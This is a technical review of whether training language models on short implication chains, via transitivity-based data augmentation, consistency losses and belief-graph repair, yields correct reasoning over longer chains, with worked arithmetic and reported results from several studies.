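# Does training on short implication chains teach language models to follow longer ones?

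## Implication chains and what counts as extending them

An implication is a statement that if one claim holds, another must hold too. If a football team won the World Cup, it reached the final, and if it reached the final, it reached the semi-finals. Transitivity is the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so a team that won the World Cup must have reached the semi-finals. Researchers have tried to train language models (the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots) to respect this rule, usually on short chains. Whether a trained model also gets longer chains right, or chains about another subject, is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on how the model is tested.

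Six claims about a World Cup team form an implication chain: it won the tournament, reached the final, reached the semi-finals, reached the quarter-finals, reached the round of 16, and survived the group stage. Each claim implies the next. (The last two differ because the tournament, since growing to 48 teams, has had a round of 32 between the group stage and the round of 16.) A hop is one step from a claim to the next, so the implication from winning to surviving the group stage spans five hops. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use the two ends of this chain as an example: a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup ought to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

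Composition means combining the separate steps of a chain to reach a distant conclusion. A model can also answer correctly because it has seen the conclusion before or because it uses a shortcut, which is a cue in the question that reveals the answer.

The same rule covers relations such as "is larger than", which much of the research uses instead of "implies". The rule can fail for everyday if-then statements because they often have exceptions. Penguins are birds and birds fly, yet penguins do not fly. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) treats even "causes" as transitive only under a formal stability assumption about the causal system. Anyone who builds training data by joining links has to check first that the rule holds, since one link with exceptions puts false labels on conclusions that depend on it.

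### Why train on short chains

The main reason is that labels for long chains can be hard to get. Anyone who follows football can check a single link of the World Cup chain at a glance, but a conclusion ten hops away in law or medicine may need an expert, or may be impossible for anyone to check directly. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) considers the case where people may be unable to supervise a model on hard tasks at all. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy data recovered 70 to 100% of the gain that training on hard data brought over an unsupervised baseline. It also reports that the benefit may begin to decline once the test items are much harder than the training items. Neither paper is about implication chains, so they give a reason to study the question more than evidence about the answer.

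Short chains are also easy to generate. Vashishtha and colleagues use a program that varies the names, the number of items and their order, and the label follows from the rule.

### Counting the implications

A chain of n items has n−1 stated links. Each pair of items gives one implication that runs forward along the chain, so there are n(n−1)/2 implications in all. Subtracting the stated links leaves (n−1)(n−2)/2 derived ones.

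| Items in the chain | Stated links | Derived implications | Total | Longest implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 hops |
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 hops |
| 15 | 14 | 91 | 105 | 14 hops |

The number of stated links grows in proportion to the chain's length, while the number of derived implications grows roughly with its square. This makes the training attractive, because if the model applied the rule, 14 checked links would be enough to answer 91 further questions.

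A chain of n items contains n−k implications of exactly k hops, so short implications outnumber long ones. Of the 91 derived implications in a 15-item chain, 46 span five hops or fewer, and a six-item chain already includes an implication of five hops. A model that had learned nothing beyond five hops could therefore still get about half of the 91 right. Accuracy on 15-item chains means little unless it is broken down by number of hops.

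In a one-way chain, the converse of each implication is false. For example, surviving the group stage does not imply winning the cup. A model that answers yes to everything would get full marks on a test without such false items.

### Consistency and truth

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes incorrect predictions, which disagree with what is known to be true, from inconsistent ones, which together break a known rule. Consistency in this sense is agreement among a model's answers, so one can measure it without knowing the right answers.

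A model can judge pairs of sentences accurately and still fail to combine those judgments consistently. Li and colleagues took a model that scored about 90% on a standard test of whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and ran it on unlabelled triples of sentences. For example, "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", which contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", so the first sentence must contradict the third. In about 46% of the triples where the model judged that the first sentence entailed the second and the second contradicted the third, it failed to conclude that the first contradicted the third.

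The opposite failure is easy to construct. Suppose a team went home after the group stage, and a model answers that the team won the cup, reached the final, reached the semi-finals, and so on down to surviving the group. All six answers are false, but they break no implication because each one implies the next.

In practice, language models can be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each financial exam question, with the options reordered, the wording changed or the text translated. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across versions, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. They measured agreement across versions rather than respect for implications, but respecting implications doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Consistency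 across versions was still informative, since the odds of error were about eight times higher where it was low.

When a model's answers break an implication, at least one of them is wrong, but as Fluri and colleagues point out, the break does not show which. A consistency loss is a training penalty that grows when a model's probabilities break a logical rule. It can therefore fall either because the model corrected its mistake or because it changed a correct answer to fit the mistake. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises a similar concern about behaviour, and treats the direction in which consistency methods push a model as something to measure case by case.

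### Where the links are, and whether the model writes its steps

Two features of the set-up decide how to read almost any result about longer chains.

Studies differ in where the model gets the links. When the premises are in the prompt, the question contains every link. A typical item from Vashishtha and colleagues is "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3?" When the facts are in the weights, the model must recall links it learned during training. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, give the example of completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item that joins the two hops.

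These settings can produce opposite results. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare familiar things, such as countries by population, without giving any relations in the prompt. They also asked the models to compare invented people by height, and gave the comparisons between neighbours in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar items and fell with distance for the new ones. Forty human participants showed the same reversal after memorising one ordering.

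Russin and colleagues' explanation is that familiar items sit at learned positions along a scale, where far-apart positions are easy to tell apart. Knowing that a windmill is larger than a toaster, for example, takes no chain of reasoning. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found such a scale inside small models trained only on neighbouring pairs, and *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports the same rise in accuracy with distance. So a model can learn one-hop comparisons and get the longest ones right without chaining.

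I think ranking claims on a single scale of difficulty is adequate if one only wants a correct ordering, but it is not enough for implication. "Argentina won the cup" does not imply "France survived the group stage", but a model relying on such a scale would conclude that it does, because the claim about France is much easier to satisfy. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) builds its task from separate branches with no relations between them. Testing a model on pairs drawn from different branches is one way to detect whether it relies on a single scale.

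Models generally draw conclusions more easily from premises in the prompt than from premises learned in training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), models that learned simple syllogisms by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) did better than chance on the conclusions, but much worse than models given the same material in the prompt.

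The other feature is whether the model may write anything before it answers. In latent reasoning it answers immediately, while in chain of thought it first writes out intermediate steps, each of which it can use for the next. Writing out the steps can greatly increase how many a model completes correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of numbers and asked for running totals. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps in a single turn, while R1, its counterpart that reasons in writing, managed over 100.

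Writing out the steps does not always help. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge statements in propositional logic, training some on full proofs and others on the verdict alone, and tested them on statements that need longer proofs. On the family with the deepest proofs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts alone beat the version trained on proofs by up to 50 percentage points, partly because long proofs sometimes never reached a verdict.

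### Four tests of generalization

The claim that a model trained on single links and two-hop implications "generalizes" could mean any of four things, listed here in rough order of difficulty.

1. New examples of the trained length. The model never saw "reaching the final implies reaching the quarter-finals", but both links behind it appeared in other two-hop examples.
2. Held-out composition. The model learned the last two links, from the quarter-finals to the round of 16 and from there to the group stage, only as single facts. No combined example used either. It must now join them.
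3. Depth extrapolation. The chain has more hops than any in training, such as the five hops from winning the cup to surviving the group stage.
4. A new domain or relation. The model trained on football and faces chains about tax law, or it trained on "implies" and faces "is older than".

Kohli and colleagues formally define the first three kinds of generalization and show how to distinguish them. Their two-hop dataset has 40,000 single facts, and the model trains on all of them. They randomly set aside 5% of these facts and build the 273,600 combined training examples only from the other 95%. Two-hop questions made from the set-aside facts then test held-out composition, because the model has seen each of these facts but never in combination. Without such a split, a high score on "unseen" questions may show only the first kind of generalization.

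The order of difficulty varies with the setup. When the premises are in the prompt and the names are random strings, as in the data of Vashishtha and colleagues, nearly every test item joins names that training never joined, so held-out composition in the sense above hardly arises. Depth is then the main test, and Vashishtha and colleagues train on chains of 3 to 6 items and test on chains of 7 to 15. They sensibly test longer names and reversed chains separately, since a model can handle longer chains and still fail when the names change. They test transfer on existing benchmarks that the training data did not include.

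A failure at two hops should also lower expectations for chains of ten. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) tested whether models could combine basic inference patterns from their training data into new inferences, in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*. The models of the time did not do so reliably.

### A baseline for k hops

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets k steps right in a row with probability pᵏ. At 95% per step, the probability of getting ten steps right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Sinha and colleagues state that this assumes p stays constant along the chain and the model never repairs a mistake. The probability of success falls to one half at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 14 steps at 95% per step and about 69 at 99%, so a small gain in per-step accuracy lets the model complete much longer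 chains.

The baseline needs an adjustment for yes-or-no questions, because a model that fails at a step can still guess the answer. If the questions are balanced, half of those guesses will be right, so ten steps at 95% accuracy each give an overall accuracy of about 0.80 rather than 0.60.

A score above the baseline suggests that the model is not taking k independent steps with the same chance of error. It may be reading the answer off a learned scale, using a shortcut, or correcting its own errors. Some chains may also be easier than others. If half the chains have steps that the model always gets right and half have steps it gets right 90% of the time, the average accuracy per step is still 95%, but the expected score over ten steps is 0.67.

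A score below the baseline suggests that steps are harder in a chain than alone. Sinha and colleagues saw this when models kept a running total over many turns without written reasoning. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its accuracy over the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a constant 99% per step would have given 86%. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) found a shortfall with only two steps. They chained pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next, and most models scored below the product of their accuracies on the separate problems. A related measure, the compositionality gap, is how often a model misses a two-hop question when it answers both single hops correctly.

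The product is a fair baseline only when the model gets a single attempt. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that when a model gets several tries and any fully correct one counts, the combined score falls below the product even if the parts are independent and no harder together than apart. For example, if a model solves each of two problems half the time, two tries raise its score on each to 75%, which gives a product of 56%. The chance that at least one try gets both problems right is only 44%.

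## Deriving examples and a loss from pairs of implications

The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives a simple example of a model violating transitivity. Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

There are two ways to train on such pairs of implications. Transitivity augmentation adds the conclusion to the training data as a new labelled example. A consistency loss compares the model's probabilities for the two implications and their conclusion, so it also works on unlabelled statements. Li and colleagues (2019) derived such a loss from a general method. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) combined a similar loss with augmentation in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*.

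### Turning the rule into a penalty

Li and colleagues worked on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (in which case the label is "neutral"). Three sentences P, H and Z make three pairs, so there are 27 ways to label them. Four rules exclude the impossible labellings:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
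- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
- If P is neutral to H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
- If P is neutral to H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

The rule for two entailments is the transitivity of implication. The rules for neutral pairs follow by elimination. For example, if H entails Z and P contradicts Z, then P and H cannot both be true, so P contradicts H and is not neutral to it. Together the four rules exclude only six of the 27 labellings.

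A model either keeps such a rule or breaks it, but gradient-based training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. A t-norm is a function that does the work of "and" for numbers between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues chose the simplest one, multiplication. Suppose the model gives probability a to "P entails H", b to "H entails Z" and c to "P entails Z". The two premises together get ab. The rule counts as fully satisfied if c is at least ab, and as satisfied to the degree c/ab if it is lower. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss:

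max(0, log a + log b − log c)

If a and b are both 0.9, their product is 0.81. The loss term is then ln(0.81/0.6), or 0.30, for a conclusion at 0.6, and zero for a conclusion at 0.81 or higher. The other three rules have terms of the same form, and the transitivity loss is the sum of all four terms over all the triples.

The same method also produces the ordinary training loss. A labelled example is a rule with no premises, "the answer is Y", and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability of Y, which is the standard cross-entropy loss. The trainer can therefore add the two losses, with a weight on the transitivity loss. Li and colleagues kept this weight small (0.001 with the full labelled data) because larger values hurt accuracy.

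Minervini and Riedel (2018) penalised broken transitivity slightly earlier, in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*. They used the minimum (the Gödel t-norm) in place of the product, so their loss is max(0, min(a, b) − c). To find sentences on which the model broke a rule, their program changed a word or added or removed a phrase, discarded edits that a language model scored as implausible, and kept those that raised the loss most. Training on these examples took one model from 47.4% to 83.3% on a test set of rule-breaking pairs. However, they built those test sets from their other rules, such as the rule that contradiction runs in both directions, so the gain does not measure transitivity.

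### What the loss changed

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model released in 2018, on two labelled inference datasets. They then continued training it with the penalties on 100,000 unlabelled triples of image captions on the same topic. They tested it on a different 100,000 triples from the same caption collection. The test therefore measures generalization to new examples of the trained length and style, which is the easiest of the four kinds.

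They measured violations in two ways. The global rate is the share of all triples on which the model breaks at least one rule. The conditional rate counts only triples where a rule applies, meaning the model's own answers on the first two pairs match the rule's "if" part. The conditional rate is needed because a model can lower the global rate simply by never accepting the premises.

| Training | Global violations | Conditional violations |
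|---|---|---|
| Labels only (fine-tuned twice) | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| Adding the symmetry loss on labelled pairs | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Adding the symmetry loss on caption pairs | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Adding the transitivity loss on caption triples | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Accuracy on the standard test fell only from 90.3% to 90.2%. The symmetry loss penalises a model that finds a contradiction between two sentences in one order but not in the other. It accounts for most of the fall in transitivity violations, even though it involves only two sentences at a time. The transitivity loss lowered the conditional violation rate only from 6.3% to 4.2%.

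The result is even weaker for implication chains. Li and colleagues also broke down one run by rule. When the model accepted that P entails H and H entails Z, it failed to conclude that P entails Z in 16.0% of cases before training with the penalties and in 15.1% after. Violations of the rule for an entailment followed by a contradiction fell from 49.6% to 46.5%. Most of the improvement came from the two rules about neutral pairs, where violations fell from 9.0% to 1.8% and from 9.3% to 4.8%.

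After training, the model labeled about 84% of the pairs neutral, up from about 60%. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate gives the share of triples to which a rule applied. For the transitivity of entailment, which applies when the model predicts entailment for both links, that share fell from about 4.4% to about 1.3%. So the model broke this rule less often mostly because it predicted fewer entailments. When it did predict entailment for both links, it was almost as likely as before to reject the conclusion.

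Some of this shift was probably correct, since two random captions on the same topic usually neither entail nor contradict each other. But the shift would lower the loss even if it were wrong. Li and colleagues note that without any labelled data, the penalties can push every answer to neutral, which breaks no rule. They also doubt that the standard test sets, which have equal numbers of each label, contain enough neutral pairs to reveal the harm.

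In the first pass through the data, with the full labelled set, only 6.8% of the random triples produced any transitivity penalty, whereas nearly all of the mirrored pairs used for symmetry produced one. Anyone applying the method to implication should build triples in which both links hold, and report the violation rate for transitivity separately, along with how often the rule applied.

Without a consistency loss, training on more labelled data did not make BERT more consistent. Its conditional violation rate was 14.8% with either 5% or 100% of the labels. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a similar problem in newer models. Fine-tuning small models on the dates of events and the coordinates of places made them much more accurate but generally less consistent.

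### Joining two questions into a third

Asai and Hajishirzi applied both methods to WIQA, a dataset of "what if" questions introduced by Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *WIQA*. Each question comes with a paragraph about a process, such as erosion, and asks whether one change leads to more of something, less of it, or has no effect. Augmentation works as follows:

1. Find two questions about the same paragraph where the effect in one is the cause in the other.
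2. Check that the answer to the question about the earlier step is "more".
3. Write a new question from the original cause to the final effect, and copy the answer from the question about the later step.

For example, one question is "If a tsunami happens, will wood be more moist?" and another is "If wood is more moist, is more weathering occurring?" The answer to both is "more". The program then adds the question of whether a tsunami leads to more weathering, with the answer "more".

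The check in step 2 is needed because a negative link would reverse the effect. But the rule, as Asai and Hajishirzi state it, also copies the answer "no effect", which is not a valid inference. A storm makes the ground wetter, and wetter ground has no effect on roof tiles, but the storm can still blow the tiles off. Anyone who trains with this procedure should join only links with a definite direction.

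Asai and Hajishirzi's loss for a joined example is |log p₁ + log p₂ − log p₃|, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the answers to the original questions and p₃ is its probability for the answer to the derived one. Unlike Li and colleagues' loss, it also penalises the model when p₃ is greater than p₁p₂. Early in training, the model's probabilities are too unreliable to be worth making consistent, so Asai and Hajishirzi set the weight of this loss to zero for the first few passes through the data and then switch it on, which they call annealing.

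With RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, the two methods together cut transitivity violations on WIQA from 10.0% to 2.5%. Test accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Their comparison on the development set separates the methods, although it pools violations of transitivity with violations of symmetry (answering "more" to a question and again to its opposite):

| Training | Accuracy | Violations of either rule |
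|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa alone | 74.9% | 12.0% |
| With the loss only | 75.8% | 11.4% |
| With augmentation only | 76.3% | 6.0% |
| With both | 77.0% | 5.8% |

Augmentation produced nearly all of the improvement in consistency, but most of the added examples did not involve chains. For WIQA, the rules could produce 50,732 new symmetric examples by swapping words for their opposites, but only 1,609 new transitive ones by joining links. Transitive examples thus made up about 3% of the pool, and Asai and Hajishirzi trained on a random half of it. The gain in accuracy could be due almost entirely to the symmetric examples. The same caution applies to their most impressive result, a rise in development accuracy from 61.1% to 73.9% when they used both methods with a fifth of the labelled data.

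Another hazard of joining true implications is that every derived example has the answer "yes". A model that always answers yes fits all of them, and a consistency loss does not penalize it, because three probabilities of 1 are consistent. *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google, answered yes to every question in five test sets after fine-tuning on 50,000 generated transitivity examples. It scored 100% on the test set for length, where every correct answer was "yes", and 0.15% on a shuffled one, where almost none were. The paper proposes a semantic loss, a related logical penalty, as a remedy. Whichever loss is used, the training data need false implications as much as the test data do.

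### What zero loss implies for a long chain

Suppose the loss of Asai and Hajishirzi reaches zero on every triple in a chain that starts A, B, C, D. For the triple A, B, C, the probability of "A implies C" must then equal the probability of "A implies B" times that of "B implies C". For the triple A, C, D, the probability of "A implies D" must equal that product times the probability of "C implies D". By induction, the probability of a k-hop implication must equal the product of the probabilities of its k links.

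If each link has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.53 at six hops and 0.48 at seven. On yes-or-no questions with a threshold of 0.5, the model would accept all seven links, reject the conclusion, and still have a perfect consistency score. The arithmetic is the same as in the baseline for k independent steps, but here the loss trains the model to become less confident as the chain grows. With link probabilities closer to 1, the product still falls below 0.5, but on longer chains.

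The loss of Li and colleagues is one-sided, so the product is only a minimum, and a model isn't penalized for being more confident in the conclusion. Other t-norms give other minimums. The Łukasiewicz t-norm, which Li and colleagues list as an alternative, replaces "and" with max(0, a + b − 1). The table shows the lowest probability that a k-hop implication can have when each link has probability 0.9 and a one-sided loss is zero on every triple.

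| Hops | Product (Li and colleagues) | Minimum (Minervini and Riedel) | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With the minimum, confidence does not decay as chains get longer, but probability theory does not support this in general. If seven links each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true can be anything from 30% to 90%, depending on how their errors overlap. The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives the bottom of that range, the minimum gives the top, and the product gives the value for independent errors. Using the minimum therefore assumes that the links tend to fail together.

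The conclusion can also be true when a link is false, so its probability can rightly be higher than the chance that every link holds. This is a reason against the two-sided loss. Suppose a model has good independent evidence for a true conclusion and gives it a probability of 0.95, while giving each of its two links 0.9. The two-sided loss is then 0.16, and the model can reduce it by lowering the conclusion's probability. The labels push that probability up, but they stop conflicting with the loss only if all the probabilities approach 1.

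Real training leaves some loss on each triple. Suppose the log probabilities are off by at most e nats on any triple (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Building a k-hop implication from single links takes k−1 joins, so the total error can reach (k−1)e. An error of 0.1 nats on one triple lowers a probability by only about 10%. Over the six joins of a seven-hop chain, the error can grow to 0.6 nats, which would lower the conclusion's probability to 0.55 even if the model were certain of every link. If each link had a probability of 0.9, the conclusion's probability could fall to 0.26.

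Joining the chain in halves rather than from one end does not help, because it still takes k−1 joins. With the minimum, fewer shortfalls add up, because only the weaker side of each join carries its shortfall forward. For seven hops joined in halves, at most three add up instead of six.

The violation rates that Li and colleagues report support the same conclusion. After training, BERT still rejected the conclusion of two accepted entailments 15.1% of the time. If each join in a seven-hop chain failed independently at that rate, all six would succeed only 37% of the time. This is a rough illustration, since BERT answers in a single step without working through the joins, but it shows that the violation rate on triples would have to be much lower before we could expect good results on long chains.

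All of these bounds assume that the loss is small on every triple, including those with long implications. Training on one-hop and two-hop implications does not ensure this. A seven-hop chain has eight items and therefore 56 triples, only six of which consist of three consecutive items. Every other triple includes at least one implication that spans three hops or more. A model could give probability 1 to every implication of one or two hops and probability 0 to everything longer, and still have zero loss on the six short triples. If a model trained only on those six gets the seven-hop conclusion right, it has therefore generalized in a way the loss did not guarantee.

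A trainer can close the gap by including triples with longer implications, which takes little extra work because the loss needs no labels. But the model has then trained on long chains, so testing it at those lengths no longer measures depth extrapolation. Judging a claim about longer chains therefore requires knowing the longest implication in both the labelled data and the triples used for the loss.

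### What the tests on WIQA covered

Neither Li and colleagues nor Asai and Hajishirzi measured consistency on anything longer than a triple. WIQA labels its questions by number of hops, so it might seem to offer indirect evidence. Tandon and colleagues had crowdworkers draw graphs of how changes influence one another in each process. They then generated a question from each path and multiplied the signs of its links to get the answer, so two negative links give a positive answer.

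However, the training set already contains questions of every length, with 6,754 one-hop, 8,969 two-hop and 4,149 three-hop questions. A good score on three-hop questions would therefore not show that a model had learned to follow chains longer than those it was trained on. Asai and Hajishirzi also do not report accuracy by number of hops. *Relevant CommonSense Subgraphs for "What if..." Procedural Reasoning* (Zheng and Kordjamshidi, 2022) has the most useful breakdown, comparing several models by number of hops, but it gives only an overall score for the augmented model.

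| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.6% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| RoBERTa | 73.5% | 63.9% | 61.1% |
| MRRG (Zheng and Kordjamshidi) | 81.0% | 72.3% | 70.4% |

MRRG adds facts from an external knowledge graph to RoBERTa. In all three models, accuracy drops by about nine points from one hop to two, and by only two or three more points after that. It is unknown whether augmentation would have reduced this drop.

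Tandon and colleagues measured consistency at up to three hops by checking whether a model's answers to two- and three-hop questions agreed with its one-hop answers. The 2019 models were far less consistent than people. No one had yet trained on WIQA with a consistency loss, and repeating the check on an augmented model would have been a natural next step.

The dataset also shows the risk of deriving labels by rule. Tandon and colleagues asked five people to answer each test question and kept only the questions on which at least three agreed, which removed 12% of them. They did not filter the training questions this way, so a model trained on WIQA learns from some derived labels that people might well dispute.

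### Five items instead of three

More recent work tests larger sets of items, but for preferences rather than implications. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked language models to compare items in pairs, such as which of two summaries is more coherent. They then drew random sets of K items and counted how many contained no cycle, meaning no sequence in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on back to A. With K = 5, this test is stricter than checking triples. If some pairs have not been compared, a cycle of four items can exist without any cycle of three, and checking triples would miss it.

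Scores for different values of K are not comparable. A model that answered at random would avoid a cycle in 75% of three-item sets but in only 12% of five-item sets. Five items have ten pairs and so 1,024 possible outcomes, of which 120 are proper rankings. (Liu and colleagues give the number of outcomes as 2 to the power K, which is too low. The exponent should be the number of pairs.)

Their training method, REPAIR, changes the training data and adds no loss term. It scores each item in a set of noisy comparisons by its wins minus losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the items by score and writes out every comparison that the ranking implies, which removes contradictions and adds derived examples. Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a dataset of human preferences, repaired it, and trained Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, on each version.

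| Training data | Five-item sets without a cycle | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 70.3% |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 70.1% |

Ordinary training on the noisy data brought most of the improvement. Repairing the data added 3.5 points, but it also increased the number of comparisons from 14,800 to 30,900, so some of that gain may come from having more data. Agreement with people did not improve, just as accuracy hardly changed in Li and colleagues' experiments.

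The result does not carry over directly to implication chains. A model can avoid cycles in its comparisons by giving every item a score, but a single scale is not enough for implication. Cycles of implications are also consistent, since if A implies B, B implies C and C implies A, the three claims are equivalent. Finally, REPAIR trains the model directly on comparisons between distant items as well as neighbouring ones.

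Letting the model reason first made its judgments less consistent in many of Liu and colleagues' tests. When Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning before comparing summaries, the share of five-item sets without a cycle fell from 91.0% to 65.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model applies a different standard to each comparison when it writes out its reasoning.

The problem also persists in larger models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on logical constraints, including transitivity. Between the smallest Gemma model and the 12-billion-parameter one, the transitivity score fell from 77.8 to 45.4, while the score for recognising mutually exclusive statements rose from 42.2 to 71.8. The Qwen3 models showed the same pattern.

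Work on training with logical penalties has continued, often with rules other than transitivity. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses three constraints to train a model to check answers: one for negation, one for solutions that reach the same answer and one for solutions that reach different answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names two recent methods for logical consistency, REPAIR and LoCo-LMs. The LoCo-LMs method trains a model to raise the probability that its beliefs as a whole satisfy given constraints.

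## Spreading consistency through a graph of beliefs

The losses described so far compare two or three judgments at a time. A belief graph covers more at once. It is a set of statements, each with the model's confidence in it, linked by implications and contradictions. Repair methods use the graph to correct the model's answers afterwards with a separate program, and leave the model unchanged. Training methods use it to change the model's weights so that its answers agree better. Repair works well on long chains, but only training could teach the model itself to follow them.

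### Repairing answers with a solver

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built a repair system around Macaw, the model that denied that sparrows have feet. It works as follows:

1. The system asks Macaw yes-or-no questions about an animal or plant, such as whether a poodle is a dog. It stores each answer, with the model's confidence as its weight.
2. It looks up constraints between the stored statements. Some are implications ("if X is a dog, X has a tail") and some are exclusions ("if X is a dog, X is not a bird"). Each constraint has a weight too.
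3. A solver looks for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total cost, where overruling an answer or breaking a constraint costs its weight.
4. When the system asks its next questions, it can put some of the stored beliefs in the prompt. Kassner and colleagues call this feedback.

Suppose Macaw answers that a poodle is a dog with confidence 0.9 and that it has no tail with confidence 0.6, and the rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule and costs 0.8. Deciding that a poodle is not a dog costs 0.9. Deciding that it has a tail costs only 0.6, so the solver flips that answer. (The real system first rescales the model's confidences to balance them against the rules.)

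When two beliefs conflict, other beliefs can determine which one the solver rejects. Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which cannot be true. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with several other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on roughly 12,500 statements about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true statements that the model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. F1 suits this data because most of the statements are false, so a model could get most of them right by rejecting everything. They measured consistency as 100 minus Li and colleagues' conditional violation rate.

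| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback, random beliefs about the same entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback, most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |

Combining the solver with relevant feedback raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6. Feedback seems to help by drawing the model's attention to a useful fact. Macaw wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but answered correctly when the prompt stated that a swallow is not a fish. The same mechanism can also spread errors. A prompt stating that a poodle is not a mammal led Macaw to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

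Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the data was labelled. Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact implied. They derived the remaining labels from the same implications and exclusions that they later gave the solver. If Macaw gets the hand-labelled facts right, a solver that follows the rules will reproduce the derived labels.

The solver also introduced mistakes. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Under several constraints, such answers counted as weak evidence that a rat is a cat, and together this evidence outweighed the correct answer.

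### Estimating the links automatically

BeliefBank needs someone to supply the constraints, and Kassner and colleagues collected 2,612 of them in advance. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Their system, ConCoRD, turns each answer into a statement and has a natural language inference model estimate the links between statements. A solver then weighs these estimates against the original model's confidence in its answers.

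On the BeliefBank data, ConCoRD raised the F1 of Macaw-Large from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. A larger, 3-billion-parameter Macaw improved by similar amounts. Macaw-Large started from a much higher F1 here than in Kassner and colleagues' test, so the two systems' final scores are not directly comparable.

Mitchell and colleagues also ran their solver with the hand-collected constraints instead of the estimated ones. For Macaw-Large, this slightly improved consistency (to 0.934) but greatly lowered F1 (to 0.862). They suggest that detecting and filtering the relations may work better than rigidly following a fixed list, which is plausible because many of the listed rules have exceptions.

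The results most relevant to implication chains come from repair with only one type of link. With entailments alone, Macaw-Large had an F1 of 0.827, no better than without any repair, while contradictions alone raised it to 0.892. The larger model showed the opposite pattern, with 0.917 from entailments and 0.865 from contradictions. An overall gain from repair therefore does not show how much the implications contributed.

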